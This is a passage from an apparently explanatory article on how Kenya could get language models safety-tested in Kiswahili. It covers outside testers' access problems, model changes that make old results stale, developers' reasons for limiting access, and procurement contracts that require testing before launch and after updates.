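Testers can find many language failures with an ordinary account. But those who send hundreds of dangerous requests can look like criminals, and the developer may suspend their accounts. The developer can also change the model without telling them, so a result from March may be wrong by May. Crampton said companies need to repeat evaluations for this reason, and outside testers need to as well.

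Developers have reason to restrict deeper access, because a version without safeguards would be dangerous if stolen, and every new partner adds to that risk. Developers could still let Kenyan testers work remotely on a system the developers control, or run the testers' questions themselves and send back the answers. With the second option, testers would have to trust that the developers hadn't left anything out.

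Thigo thinks governments have the most influence just before they sign a contract, when companies want their business. He suggested writing safety tests and audits into the contract, avoiding dependence on a single supplier, and giving officials negotiation guides. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the country's safety institute can test it in Kiswahili before launch and after every major update. Several countries could ask for the same terms together.

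Such a contract would cover only the product for sale, so it would be unlikely to give Kenya access to a developer's most capable unreleased models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Kenya would probably have to rely on a partner such as Britain's institute to include Kiswahili in its own tests of those models and share the results.
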